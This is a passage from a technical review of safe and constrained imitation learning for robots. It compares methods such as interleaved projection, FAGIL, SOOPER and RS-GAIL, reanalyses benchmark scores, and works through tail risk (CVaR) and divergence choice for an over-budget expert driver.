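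The proof requires that each safety step move the network's outputs roughly towards the safe set, although all states share the same parameters. Let κ_S be the relative error of these steps, and κ that of the cloning steps. The method reaches the safe set if κ_S stays below 1. If κ + κ_S is also below 1, the final distance from the best safe imitation is at most

(κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S)

times the distance between the demonstrations and the safe set. With errors of 0.1 and 0.2, this factor is 0.43. The projections must be recalculated at every safety step. If they stay fixed during a block of steps, the network has to be able to reproduce them exactly, and it otherwise can stall outside the safe set.

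Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. The expert, a planning algorithm, laps quickly but breaks the limits in 26% of episodes by leaving the permitted part of the track or turning too far off course. They used DAgger, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's procedure in which the expert labels states the learner reaches, to give it examples of how to recover from its mistakes.

| Training method | Violating episodes | Mean lap time |
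|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning an expert corrected by a safety filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Weighted penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Weighted penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty weight set by dual ascent, two settings | 15.6% and 12.8% | 5.201 s and 5.178 s |
| Interleaved projection, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Interleaving therefore cut violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car, leaving about a sixth as many as the best weighted penalty. In interleaving, the weight only scales the safety steps. Weights of 10 and 100 worked well, but with weights of 1 or less the car still violated the limits in 13% of episodes, because the steps were too small to correct the policy fully. Interleaving also takes more computation, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When Cao and Borrelli gave the weighted penalty as many safety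 updates as interleaving, at a weight of 10, its violations fell only to 5.7% and its laps remained slower.

They state that the conditions of their analysis do not hold in racing. The filter corrects only 6–7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and about nine tenths of the resulting change in the network's outputs occurs on states that need no correction. As a result, κ_S is about 0.94 or higher, and κ + κ_S is no longer below 1.

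The gain came instead from the data, because the safety steps changed which states the car visited early in training and therefore which states the expert labelled. To check this, Cao and Borrelli used plain cloning to train policies from scratch on the final dataset of an interleaved run. These policies violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for policies trained on the dataset of an ordinary cloning run. They didn't repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so it is unclear how much of interleaving's advantage over the penalty also comes from the data.

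This qualification matters for the courier company, which has a fixed set of recordings and perhaps no driver available to label new states, so it could lose most of the benefit seen in racing. Cao and Borrelli also ran a simpler control experiment in which about 70% of states needed correction. There the safety steps alone reduced violations to between 0% and 1%, so fixed recordings might be enough if unsafe actions are common in them.

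The proof covers only the states in the training data, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback. Projection can also enforce a budget on expected cost. Cao and Borrelli cite PCPO, which does this by alternating objective and constraint updates. SPACE, covered in a later section on over-budget experts, also works with expected cost.

### A safety layer inside the policy

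A filter that stays in place can offer a stronger guarantee, because it also covers states that are missing from the training data. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) builds such a filter into the policy and trains the two together with GAIL. The method, FAGIL, needs a model of how the vehicle moves, limits on how fast other road users can move or accelerate, and a few fallback manoeuvres such as an emergency brake.

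An action counts as safe if some later manoeuvre would avoid a collision whatever the other agents do. FAGIL can't check every possible action, so it divides them into boxes and checks one action or a few in each. Suppose the action at a box's centre leaves a worst-case gap of 2 metres, and changing the action by one unit can alter the gap by at most 4 metres. Every action within half a unit of the centre is then safe. The layer leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if its box is safe. If the box is unsafe, the layer shifts and rescales the box onto the nearest safe one.

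GAIL's policy update needs the probability density of the final action. Since several proposals can lead to the same final action, FAGIL adds up their densities, adjusted for the rescaling. It also stores a fallback manoeuvre at every step and executes it if no safe box remains at the next step. If the vehicle starts with a safe action available, it stays safe for the whole horizon, provided that the model and the limits on other road users are correct.

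It would be much easier to train an ordinary imitator and add the layer afterwards. That is just as safe, but Geiger and Straehle show that it can imitate much worse. If the imitator trains with the layer and its average state-action distribution ends up within ε of the demonstrator's (in total variation distance), the difference in expected total cost over T steps is at most

2 ε T × the largest cost per step.

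Here, "cost" means the unknown quantity that the demonstrator was minimising. The bound is linear in T because training matched a distribution that was measured with the layer in place and so includes any detours the layer causes.

Adding the layer afterwards breaks that link. In Geiger and Straehle's example, a driver always stays in lane. Without the layer, an imitator drifts towards danger with a small probability δ at each step, continues into an unsafe position, and recovers because it has learned how to from there. The layer blocks the unsafe position, leaving only an action that leads onto the side strip. The imitator never went there in training, so it doesn't know how to return and stays there for the rest of the trip.

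With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the imitator without a layer spends about 0.2 steps out of its lane on average, while the one with the added layer spends about 5. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.4 and 19. Doubling the trip roughly quadruples the time out of lane with the added layer, because a longer trip has more chances to get stuck and more time left afterwards. Error in behavioural cloning can show the same T² growth. Geiger and Straehle prove that the error with the added layer can grow this fast and, under a condition on which states the imitator visits, that it can't grow faster.

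The analysis assumes that the demonstrator is always safe and that the layer changes only actions that the demonstrator never takes. According to Geiger and Straehle, an unsafe demonstrator would further increase the advantage of training with the layer. But the linear bound would become less useful, because a safe imitator can't closely match an unsafe demonstrator's behaviour, so ε would stay large.

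In practice the difference was small. On recorded motorway driving, both versions of the layer eliminated crashes and road departures, compared with 11–13% for plain GAIL and 11–22% for GAIL with a collision penalty. Over four seconds, the average displacement from the human driver's path was 0.57 to 0.60 for FAGIL and 0.59 to 0.60 when the layer was added afterwards. Geiger and Straehle call the gap rather narrow. Four seconds may be too short for quadratic growth to matter. Both versions imitated the driver less closely than plain GAIL, whose average displacement was 0.44 to 0.47.

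The main weakness is the number of boxes. Ten intervals per dimension give 100 boxes for a vehicle's two controls but a trillion for a robot with 12 joints. Planning for the worst case also makes the vehicle drive cautiously. In the courier's yard, where any forklift could turn sharply, the layer might rule out most routes.

### Tracking spent cost at run time

A robot can also watch its budget while it works. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this for expected total cost, with a method called SOOPER. It starts with a safe but unambitious policy, such as always taking the detour, and a learned model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

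discounted cost spent so far + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t),

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the proposed action and following the safe policy from then on. It is pessimistic because it adds an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 4 seconds in the yard, and the robot has already spent 1.5. If a shortcut and the safe way out of it would add 2 seconds on a pessimistic estimate, the total is 3.5 and the robot may take it. If they would add 3 seconds, the total is 4.5 and the safe policy takes over. Because Q includes the time spent getting out, the switch happens while the robot can still expect to finish within budget.

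Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot uses during training meets the expected-cost budget. Lagrangian training has no such guarantee, since λ normally starts too low and rises only after the robot has gone over budget. The proof assumes that the safe policy is safe in the true environment, that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty, and that dynamics and costs change smoothly. A company can test the first assumption fairly directly, but an overconfident model is harder to spot and would make the robot switch to the safe policy too late.

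SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on all five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three obstacles. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the reward of the original safe policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

The run-time test can be much stricter than the budget requires. In the first version of the courier example, the best feasible policy takes the yard on 40% of trips. But SOOPER tests each trip separately, and a trip through the yard has a cost of 10 against a budget of 4, so it would never let the robot enter. A budget that only some trips are meant to use up therefore needs a method that works with averages over trips, such as a multiplier or alternating updates. The test also doesn't cap the cost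 of each trip, because Q is an expectation and the actual cost can be higher after the safe policy takes over.

SOOPER learns from a given reward, but its safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned policy chooses its proposals, so an imitator could propose the actions instead. As with the safety layer, the imitator would have to train with the switch in place. SOOPER does this in its learned model by ending each simulated trip where the safe policy would take over and giving a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. In adversarial imitation, that estimate would need updating whenever the discriminator changed.

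## Measured results and the limits of an average-cost guarantee

Shao and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of the adversarial methods described in the last three sections. They compared LGAIL, CCIL, MALM and CVAG with three learners that ignore cost: behavioural cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn, which learns a single value function instead of a discriminator and a reward.

### Twelve tasks and seven methods

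Six of the tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. One of three robots (Point, Car or Doggo) must reach a goal or press the right button, and each step in a hazard or in contact with a wrong button incurs a cost of 1. The other six are standard walking, running and swimming tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, to which Shao and colleagues added costs. A step incurs a cost of 1 if the robot's actions are too large (HalfCheetah and Hopper), if large actions and contact forces together pass a threshold (Ant and Humanoid), or if the robot moves too fast (Swimmer and Walker2d).

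The experts were policies trained by constrained reinforcement learning with the true reward. Each learner received ten recorded episodes per task and ran with five random seeds. The final scores average the last 100 training rounds and use three measures:

- Recovered return is the learner's true reward as a percentage of the expert's.
- Cost violation is the amount by which the learner's cost per episode exceeds the expert's average, or zero if it doesn't.
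- Penalised return combines the two. With R for reward, J for cost and E for the expert, it is R/R_E − 1.2 × max(J/J_E − 1, 0).

| Method | Tasks with a violation | Largest violation | Recovered return, mean of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 7 | 393 | 57% |
| IQ-Learn | 3 | 417 | 9% |
| GAIL | 12 | 392 | 83% |
| LGAIL | 8 | 13 | 70% |
| CCIL | 7 | 11 | 73% |
| MALM | 6 | 13 | 75% |
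| CVAG | 5 | 5 | 65% |

GAIL imitates the expert best but exceeds its cost on every task. On HalfCheetah, GAIL recovers 95% of the expert's return with a violation of 392, while MALM recovers 81% with no violation. The HalfCheetah cost counts steps whose actions pass a threshold, so slightly larger actions may be enough to raise the count from the expert's 547 to GAIL's 940. On Humanoid, GAIL earns 23% more reward than the expert at 36% more cost, presumably because the constraint limited the expert's reward.

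A low violation count can also mean that the robot isn't doing the task. IQ-Learn has no violation on nine tasks, but it recovers no return on three of them. None of the seven methods recovers more than 45% of the expert's return on either Doggo task, so the many zero violations there aren't much of an achievement. But on Hopper, CCIL recovers 99.7% of the expert's return without a violation, so staying within the expert's cost barely hurt its imitation.

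### How far the scores separate the methods

Shao and colleagues conclude that MALM balances reward and cost best. It has the highest penalised return on five tasks, but the printed scores don't follow the stated formula. On Ant, GAIL recovers 96% of the expert's return at 137% of the expert's cost. Its score should therefore be 0.96 − 1.2 × 0.37, or about 0.51. The printed score is −0.69, which is what the formula gives if 1 is not subtracted from the cost ratio. Many other entries fit this altered formula with a weight of 1.1 or 1.2, and those for HalfCheetah fit a weight of about 4.

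Without the subtraction, a run that is barely over the expert's cost loses more than one point. This explains many of the large spreads between seeds. On Swimmer, CCIL scores 0.70 ± 0.49 and MALM 0.46 ± 0.60, which fits one CCIL seed and two MALM seeds ending slightly over. MALM scores lower even though its average violation is smaller (0.37 against 0.51, where the expert's cost is 64) and the recovered returns are almost equal.

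Applying the stated formula to the published returns and violations gives a much closer contest.

| Mean penalised return | As printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| MALM | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CCIL | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CVAG | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| LGAIL | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| GAIL | −0.80 | 0.54 |

MALM still leads, but most of its advantage over CCIL comes from HalfCheetah. Without that task, their averages are 0.73 and 0.72. CVAG also no longer stands out on speed limits. It leads on Walker2d by 0.97 to 0.73 as printed, but ties with CCIL at 0.97 after recalculation.

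Many of the violations are also too small to mean much, because the expert's average cost is estimated from only ten episodes. Its standard error is about 7 on Walker2d and 25 on Ant, taking the printed spreads as standard deviations. All 12 of GAIL's violations exceed one standard error, as do seven of LGAIL's eight, but only three of CCIL's seven, two of MALM's six and one of CVAG's five do. Adding a cost term to GAIL clearly removes most of its excess cost, but the order of CCIL, MALM and CVAG is much less certain.

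Five seeds are few for such a ranking. *CRAX*, a benchmark, tests how the number of seeds affects results by running every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs gave similar scores by chance. Ordinary settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Lowering PPO's clipping range, which limits the size of a policy update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of the previous leader. Shao and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all 12 tasks, so some of the differences between their methods may come from the settings.

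### An expensive expert and a stricter limit

A violation of zero means only that the learner incurs no more cost than the expert, and the experts' costs are high. In Safety Gym, their average cost per episode ranges from 45 on CarGoal1 to 197 on CarButton1. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode is below 25, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the same limit for its versions of the Point and Car goal tasks. A learner with zero violation on CarButton1 could therefore incur nearly eight times the cost these benchmarks allow. The limit of 25 is a convention, and the tasks aren't identical, but a test that takes its limit from the expert gives a company little evidence that a learner can meet a lower one.

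Only LGAIL had a limit below the expert's cost (90% of the lowest-cost expert episode), but Shao and colleagues scored it against the expert's average. On Swimmer, LGAIL's limit must have been roughly 56 and the expert averages 64, but LGAIL ended at about 72. This is odd if LGAIL and CCIL differed only in their limits, because a stricter limit should raise the multiplier sooner and lower the learner's final cost. Differences in settings or code may be responsible. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well adversarial imitation can meet a prescribed budget, which matters most for the courier company.

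No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to include LGAIL, CCIL, MALM or CVAG. In the closest study, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) test their method, SafeQIL, against imitation and inverse constrained learning baselines. SafeQIL observes the task reward but no costs, so it solves a different problem.

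### What an average leaves open

Suppose 99 of every 100 trips by the courier robot cost nothing and the other ends in a collision that costs 2,000. The average cost is 20, so the robot meets a budget of 25. Since costs can't be negative, this budget allows at most one trip in 80 to cost 2,000 or more, but a company might well find that many collisions unacceptable.

The usual measure of this kind of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. CVaR at level 0.1 averages the worst 10%. In the collision example it is 200, because a tenth of the trips in that worst group have a cost of 2,000 and the rest have a cost of zero. If costs are never negative, CVaR at level 0.1 can be up to ten times the mean.

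A limit on CVaR is much stricter than the same limit on the mean. If each trip through the yard has a cost of 10 and the mean cost per trip must be no more than 4, the courier's robot may use the yard on 40% of trips. If the mean cost of the worst tenth of trips must be no more than 4, it may use the yard on only 4% of all trips.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far costs in the worst episodes exceed the budget. They ran the final policies of five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms for 100 episodes each on three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the cost limit into each trust-region step, passed the usual average-cost test with a mean of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes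 averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost. CPO's return was only 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 failed the average-cost test.

A multiplier trained on average cost can't correct this. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, its update depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget, so two policies with the same mean cost change λ by the same amount, even if one has occasional disasters.

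An exact copy of the expert has the same distribution of costs, but a near match gives a weaker guarantee about the worst outcomes. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the gap in CVaR at level α can be 1/α times as large as the Wasserstein distance between the occupancy measures. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the courier example, if an imperfect copy adds a collision costing 2,000 to one trip in 1,000, the mean cost rises by 2, but the average over the worst tenth of trips can rise by 20.

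### Risk-sensitive GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues designed risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL) to copy the expert's tail as well as its average. In their formulation, the learner minimises its expected total loss subject to its CVaR being no higher than the expert's. The loss is the unknown quantity that the expert was minimising, so a discriminator has to stand in for it, as in GAIL. With a weight λ on the constraint, the learner and the discriminator compete over

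mean loss + λ × CVaR of the loss,

compared between learner and expert. Each training round collects a batch of whole episodes, adds up the discriminator's loss over each one and finds the threshold that separates the worst share α. Episodes beyond the threshold then have a weight of 1 + λ/α in the comparison of visits, against 1 for the others. Lacotte and colleagues choose λ by grid search instead of updating it during training.

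RS-GAIL was tested on four simulated tasks with added randomness, because the original versions are deterministic and leave little tail risk to control. The table gives the average score in the worst 30% of episodes for three of these tasks, and higher is better. RAIL, an earlier method, compares the learner's tail with the expert's average.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
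| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

On CartPole, in which the learner balances a pole on a cart, GAIL's mean score was only 11% below the expert's, but its score in the worst 30% of episodes was 63% below. RS-GAIL cut these gaps to 4% and 29%. On Hopper and Walker, its lead over RAIL was well within the error margins. This may be because λ was only 0.05 there, which gives the worst episodes just 17% more weight than the rest, whereas on CartPole they had 2.7 times the weight of the rest. On the fourth task, a swinging pendulum, no method came close to the expert's performance.

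Lacotte and colleagues describe the advantage as statistically significant when they average each measure over the ten best of the last 100 policies. They select those policies by the same measure they report, which favours every method.

RS-GAIL also needs more data. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert episodes, ten times as many as Shao and colleagues, because only episodes in the tail help to estimate the tail. With ten episodes and α = 0.1, the expert's tail would contain a single episode.

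For the courier company, the larger problem is that RS-GAIL holds the learner to the expert's risk. If the driver has a serious collision every 100 trips, the robot may have one as well. A stated limit on the tail of a labelled cost would need a different constraint,

ν + E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] / α ≤ b, for some threshold ν,

where C is the total cost of an episode. This isn't linear in the ordinary occupancy measure, because it depends on how costs add up within one episode. If the learner's state includes the cost so far, the constraint becomes linear again for each fixed ν, and the duality theory of the earlier sections applies. The price is a larger state space and an extra search over ν.

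### When a tighter constraint reduces the tail

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail within the budget, using four kinds of stronger constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards:

- A gate lets the policy pursue reward only in states that a learned critic predicts to be safe, and otherwise makes it reduce the predicted danger.
- The remaining budget becomes part of the state, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out.
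- The multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- The cost critic predicts a whole distribution of future costs, and the policy step penalises its upper end.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened on PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. On PointButton1, that average was between 200 and 420 for two of the four methods. A robot that no longer pursues its goal can still incur a high cost, for example by stopping inside a hazard.

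Results were much better on locomotion tasks with a speed limit. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods brought the tail within the budget without losing return, including plain Lagrangian training with a budget set below the actual one. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can do this by slowing down a little. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned almost no reward.

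If this explanation is right, the company can check before any training whether a stricter budget is likely to help, by counting how many of the driver's recorded good trips also had a low cost. If many did, a stricter budget will probably reduce the tail of high-cost trips with little loss in performance. If nearly all the good trips go through the yard, a stricter budget may only produce a robot that delivers nothing.

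The update rule may matter too. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) compute each policy gradient at a slightly worse policy near the current one. In a simplified analysis, this gives rare unsafe actions more weight and rare safe actions less. They added the change to several standard algorithms and tested them on two walking tasks where each fall counts as a violation. The algorithms lowered the average cost with or without the change, but only the modified versions consistently shrank the tail of the cost distribution. On the harder task, the 80th percentile of cost improved, but the 95th stayed close to one fall per episode.

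None of these 2026 experiments involved imitation. An imitator does have one advantage, because its discriminator penalises unfamiliar behaviour, including most kinds of accident the expert never had. However, the discriminator can easily miss rare accidents.

### Sampling error in measured cost

The discussion so far assumes that the measured cost is accurate. In the collision example, the cost of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 199, so an average over 100 trips has a standard error of about 20, as large as the average. Reducing the standard error to 2 would take about 10,000 trips.

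*CRAX* uses 128 evaluation episodes, more than many studies. A robot that collides in 1% of episodes has a true average cost of 20, which is within a budget of 25. Over 128 episodes, it would have no collisions 28% of the time, giving a measured cost of zero, and two or more collisions 37% of the time, putting its measured cost over budget. A robot with twice the collision rate has a true average cost of 40, but it would pass the same test 27% of the time. Even if a robot has no collisions in 128 episodes, its collision rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, with an average cost of about 46.

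Training uses far smaller samples. With two episodes per round, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments on 1,000-step tasks, 98% of rounds would contain no collision. The multiplier would fall slightly in each of those rounds and rise about 39 times as much in a round with a collision, so its changes would mostly reflect chance.

Reporting a second number beside the average takes little extra work. Cao and Borrelli give the share of episodes with any violation, which doesn't depend on the cost assigned to a collision. *SafeMIL* (2025), on learning from fixed recordings, reports both mean cost and CVaR. These figures also need large samples, since the worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten episodes.

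### Discounted cost and cost per episode

The theory in the earlier sections limits discounted cost, but most experiments report the undiscounted total per episode. *CRAX* defines its constraint on discounted cost but compares the undiscounted total with the limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming also use undiscounted totals to evaluate policies whose value functions were trained on discounted totals.

Discounted and total costs can differ a lot. With CCIL's discount factor of 0.995 and costs spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a discounted cost of 25 corresponds to a total of about 126. Timing matters even more. If the robot spends the first 100 steps of an episode in the yard at a cost of 1 per step, its discounted cost is 79. If it spends the last 100 steps there, its discounted cost is 0.9, although the risk to the forklift drivers is the same. A purely discounted limit therefore favors policies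 that postpone danger.

For collisions, the undiscounted total is usually the right quantity, since a late collision does as much damage as an early one. A company that trains with discounting should at least check the undiscounted total afterwards, and choose a discount factor close enough to 1 that the end of a trip still counts.

### Costs incurred during training

Training may go far over budget even if the final policy stays within it, which matters if the robot learns in the real yard. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once they have converged.

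*CRAX* measures this with cumulative violation, the average excess over the cost limit during training as a fraction of that limit. On a task where a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit, four algorithms ended within the cost limit, but three of them had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, had an average excess larger than the limit itself, and it was also the fastest learner overall. The PID version of the multiplier update had a lower cumulative violation than the ordinary version on every task where either exceeded the limit, an advantage that comparisons of final policies would miss.

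Shao and colleagues also recorded cost throughout training. GAIL usually had the highest cost per step, and LGAIL often had higher costs than their own methods. None of these methods limits the cost of early rounds, and CCIL and MALM start with λ at 0.01, so at first they are nearly the same as plain GAIL.

Vignola and colleagues instead require the expected cost to be within the limit in every training episode. Their method, SBSRL, samples several plausible models of the environment based on the data so far and accepts only policies that meet a stricter limit in all of them. As data accumulates, the models' predictions differ less and the robot can attempt more. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit, given enough sampled models and at least one policy known from the start to be safe. As with SOOPER, the guarantee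 covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of a training episode can still exceed the limit.

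## When the expert exceeds the budget

If the courier's driver costs more per trip than the company allows, a perfect copy of the driver also exceeds the budget. More data and longer training can't help, because the constraint rules out the driver's policy. The robot has to depart from that policy, the multiplier λ is positive at the optimum, and by complementary slackness the robot's cost exactly equals the budget. In the two-route example, only one split between the yard and the detour uses the whole budget, so that split is the solution. With three or more routes, many splits use the whole budget, and the choice among them depends on the divergence.

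### Three routes and three closest policies

Suppose the driver can go around the yard at a cost of 0, along its edge at a cost of 1, or through the middle at a cost of 2. The driver takes these routes on 10%, 30% and 60% of trips respectively, so the expected cost per trip is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, which exceeds the budget of 0.8.

Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the robot's probabilities and q₀, q₁ and q₂ for the driver's. The robot's probabilities sum to 1, and p₁ + 2p₂ = 0.8 because the robot uses the whole budget. Every solution of these two equations has the form

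(p₀, p₁, p₂) = (0.2 + t, 0.8 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.4,

where t is the share of trips through the middle. Each extra trip through the middle takes two trips away from the edge and sends the other one around the yard. To find the best t, differentiate each divergence with respect to t and set the result to zero.

- Reverse KL gives log(p₀/q₀) − 2 log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) = 0. The ratio p/q therefore falls by the same factor, e^(−λ), for each extra unit of cost. Writing x for this factor, the budget becomes 0.72x² + 0.06x − 0.08 = 0, so x = 0.294.
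- Forward KL gives q₀/p₀ − 2q₁/p₁ + q₂/p₂ = 0. Here the inverse ratio q/p rises by the same amount, λ, for each unit of cost, so that p = q / (1 + λ(c − 0.8)) for a route of cost c. The probabilities sum to 1 at λ = 0.987.
- Jensen-Shannon gives log D₀ − 2 log D₁ + log D₂ = 0, where D = p/(p + q) is GAIL's best discriminator. D falls by a constant factor, which is 0.602.

| | Around | Edge | Middle | λ |
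|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | |
| Reverse KL | 0.416 | 0.367 | 0.216 | 1.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.454 | 0.292 | 0.254 | 0.51 |
| Forward KL | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.275 | 0.99 |

Each of the robot's rows has an expected cost of 0.8, apart from rounding. (The Jensen-Shannon multiplier is the one for GAIL's objective.)

In the Jensen-Shannon case, the discriminator's reward −log D is 0.20 for going around, 0.71 for the edge and 1.21 for the middle. The middle is the riskiest route, but it still earns six times the reward of going around because the driver took it much more often than the robot now does. Subtracting the penalties λc of 0, 0.51 and 1.01 leaves 0.20 for each route. The reward and the penalty oppose each other throughout training, so if an engineer removed the cost term for a final round of fine-tuning, the robot would start to return to the yard.

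### Choosing a divergence

The three policies look similar because the costs are close together. If the route through the middle cost 10 instead of 2, with everything else the same, the robot would take it on 1.6% of trips under reverse KL, 3.1% under Jensen-Shannon and 5.5% under forward KL. A route's probability falls exponentially with its cost under reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion under forward KL. An imitator that uses forward KL therefore keeps more of an over-budget expert's highest-cost behavior, and meets the budget by giving up more of the moderately costly behavior.

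A learner that minimizes forward KL can't completely drop anything the expert does, because, as *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* points out, the divergence would then be infinite. Reverse KL remains finite when the learner gives up the middle route, at 0.92, compared with 0.45 for the best policy in the table.

That paper groups Jensen-Shannon with forward KL as a divergence that covers all of an expert's behaviours, but *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* describes GAIL, which minimizes Jensen-Shannon, as closer to methods that concentrate on one behaviour. In the three-route example, Jensen-Shannon falls between the two.

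Reverse KL looks like the better choice for an over-budget expert, but it is harder to use. According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, the learner in the adversarial form optimises only a bound on a bound, the ideal discriminator involves a density ratio that may be complicated, and training may converge slowly. Reverse KL also fails when the recordings contain no behaviour within the budget, a case discussed below.

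The robot still drives through the middle of the yard on more than a fifth of its trips, whichever divergence the company picks, even though the method is working correctly. Gao and colleagues warn that a budget on expected cost doesn't guarantee safety on individual trajectories. An over-budget expert makes this problem worse, since the closest feasible policy uses much of its budget on the risk the expert prefers. To bring the middle route down to 5% of trips, the company would need a much lower budget, about 0.33 under reverse KL and 0.15 under forward KL.

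A simpler option is to add a second constraint that limits the middle route to 5% of trips. With the budget still at 0.8, the robot then goes around on 25% of trips, along the edge on 70% and through the middle on 5%. All three divergences give this answer because only this split reaches both limits exactly.

### Discarding the costly demonstrations

An engineer could instead discard every recorded trip that costs more than the budget and clone the rest. Here that leaves only the trips around the yard, because the edge and middle trips all cost more than 0.8. The resulting robot never enters the yard, uses none of its budget and copies only a tenth of the driver's trips. Its policy has a reverse KL of 2.30 from the driver's, about five times that of the best feasible policy.

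The filter is too strict because it applies a limit on the average to each trip separately. If the company discarded only the middle trips, a quarter of the rest would go around and three quarters along the edge, for an average cost of 0.75, which is within budget. It could also keep each trip with probability e^(−λc). At the reverse-KL multiplier of 1.22, it would keep all the zero-cost trips, 29% of the edge trips and 9% of the middle ones. That leaves about 24 of 100 recordings, compared with 10 under the strict filter, and a policy cloned from those 24 approximates the reverse-KL solution.

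Filtering works reasonably well in practice. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares cloning all recorded trajectories with cloning only those that satisfy the constraint. The table gives averages for the paper's three groups of simulated tasks. Rewards are scaled so that 1 is the highest observed for a task, and costs so that 1 is the limit.

| Tasks | Reward, all data | Cost, all data | Reward, safe data | Cost, safe data |
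|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Policies cloned from all the data exceeded the cost limit on 17 of the 23 tasks listed, and policies cloned from only the safe data exceeded it on four. The amount of reward lost by filtering out unsafe data varied widely. On a walking robot with a speed limit, filtering cut the cost from 3.88 to 0.04 and left the reward at 0.79. On PointGoal2, a navigation task with many hazards, it cut the reward almost in half. This fits Tetteh and Fleming's finding that speed limits are easy to meet without giving up reward, but hazards are hard to avoid without doing so.

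On one driving task, the filtered clone's cost rose from 1.8 to 3.25 and its reward fell from 0.42 to 0.17. The benchmark's discussion doesn't explain this case. The filter may have left too little data, or the result may be due to chance. A filter selects trips by how they turned out, so it keeps reckless trips that happened to end well. In the earlier example of a yard that is empty on half of all days, keeping only the recordings with no cost has much the same effect as reweighting whole trips, and the robot still enters the yard on two thirds of its trips.

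The benchmark is also a favourable test because it contains over 75,000 trajectories, intended to range from safe to unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses it for that mixture. A single over-budget driver may supply far fewer safe examples. The benchmark has an option to remove the trajectories that combine low cost with high reward, and the remaining data would resemble that of an excessively risky expert. Comparing filtering methods on such data would be more informative for the courier company than the averages above.

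### Whether the recordings show a safer way

Both reweighting and adversarial training with a multiplier rely on the recordings containing some behaviour that stays within the budget. The recordings in the three-route example do, because the driver went around the yard on a tenth of trips. The learner therefore has examples of how to drive that route properly and only has to take it more often.

Suppose instead that the driver took the edge on a third of trips and the middle on two thirds, and never used the road around the yard. Every recorded trip has a cost of at least 1, so no reweighting of those trips can bring the average down to the budget of 0.8. Reverse KL has no solution, because it is infinite for any policy that leaves the recorded routes. Jensen-Shannon remains finite, and its best feasible policy takes the edge on 34% of trips and the middle on 23%. On the other 43%, the robot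 does something with zero cost that the driver never did.

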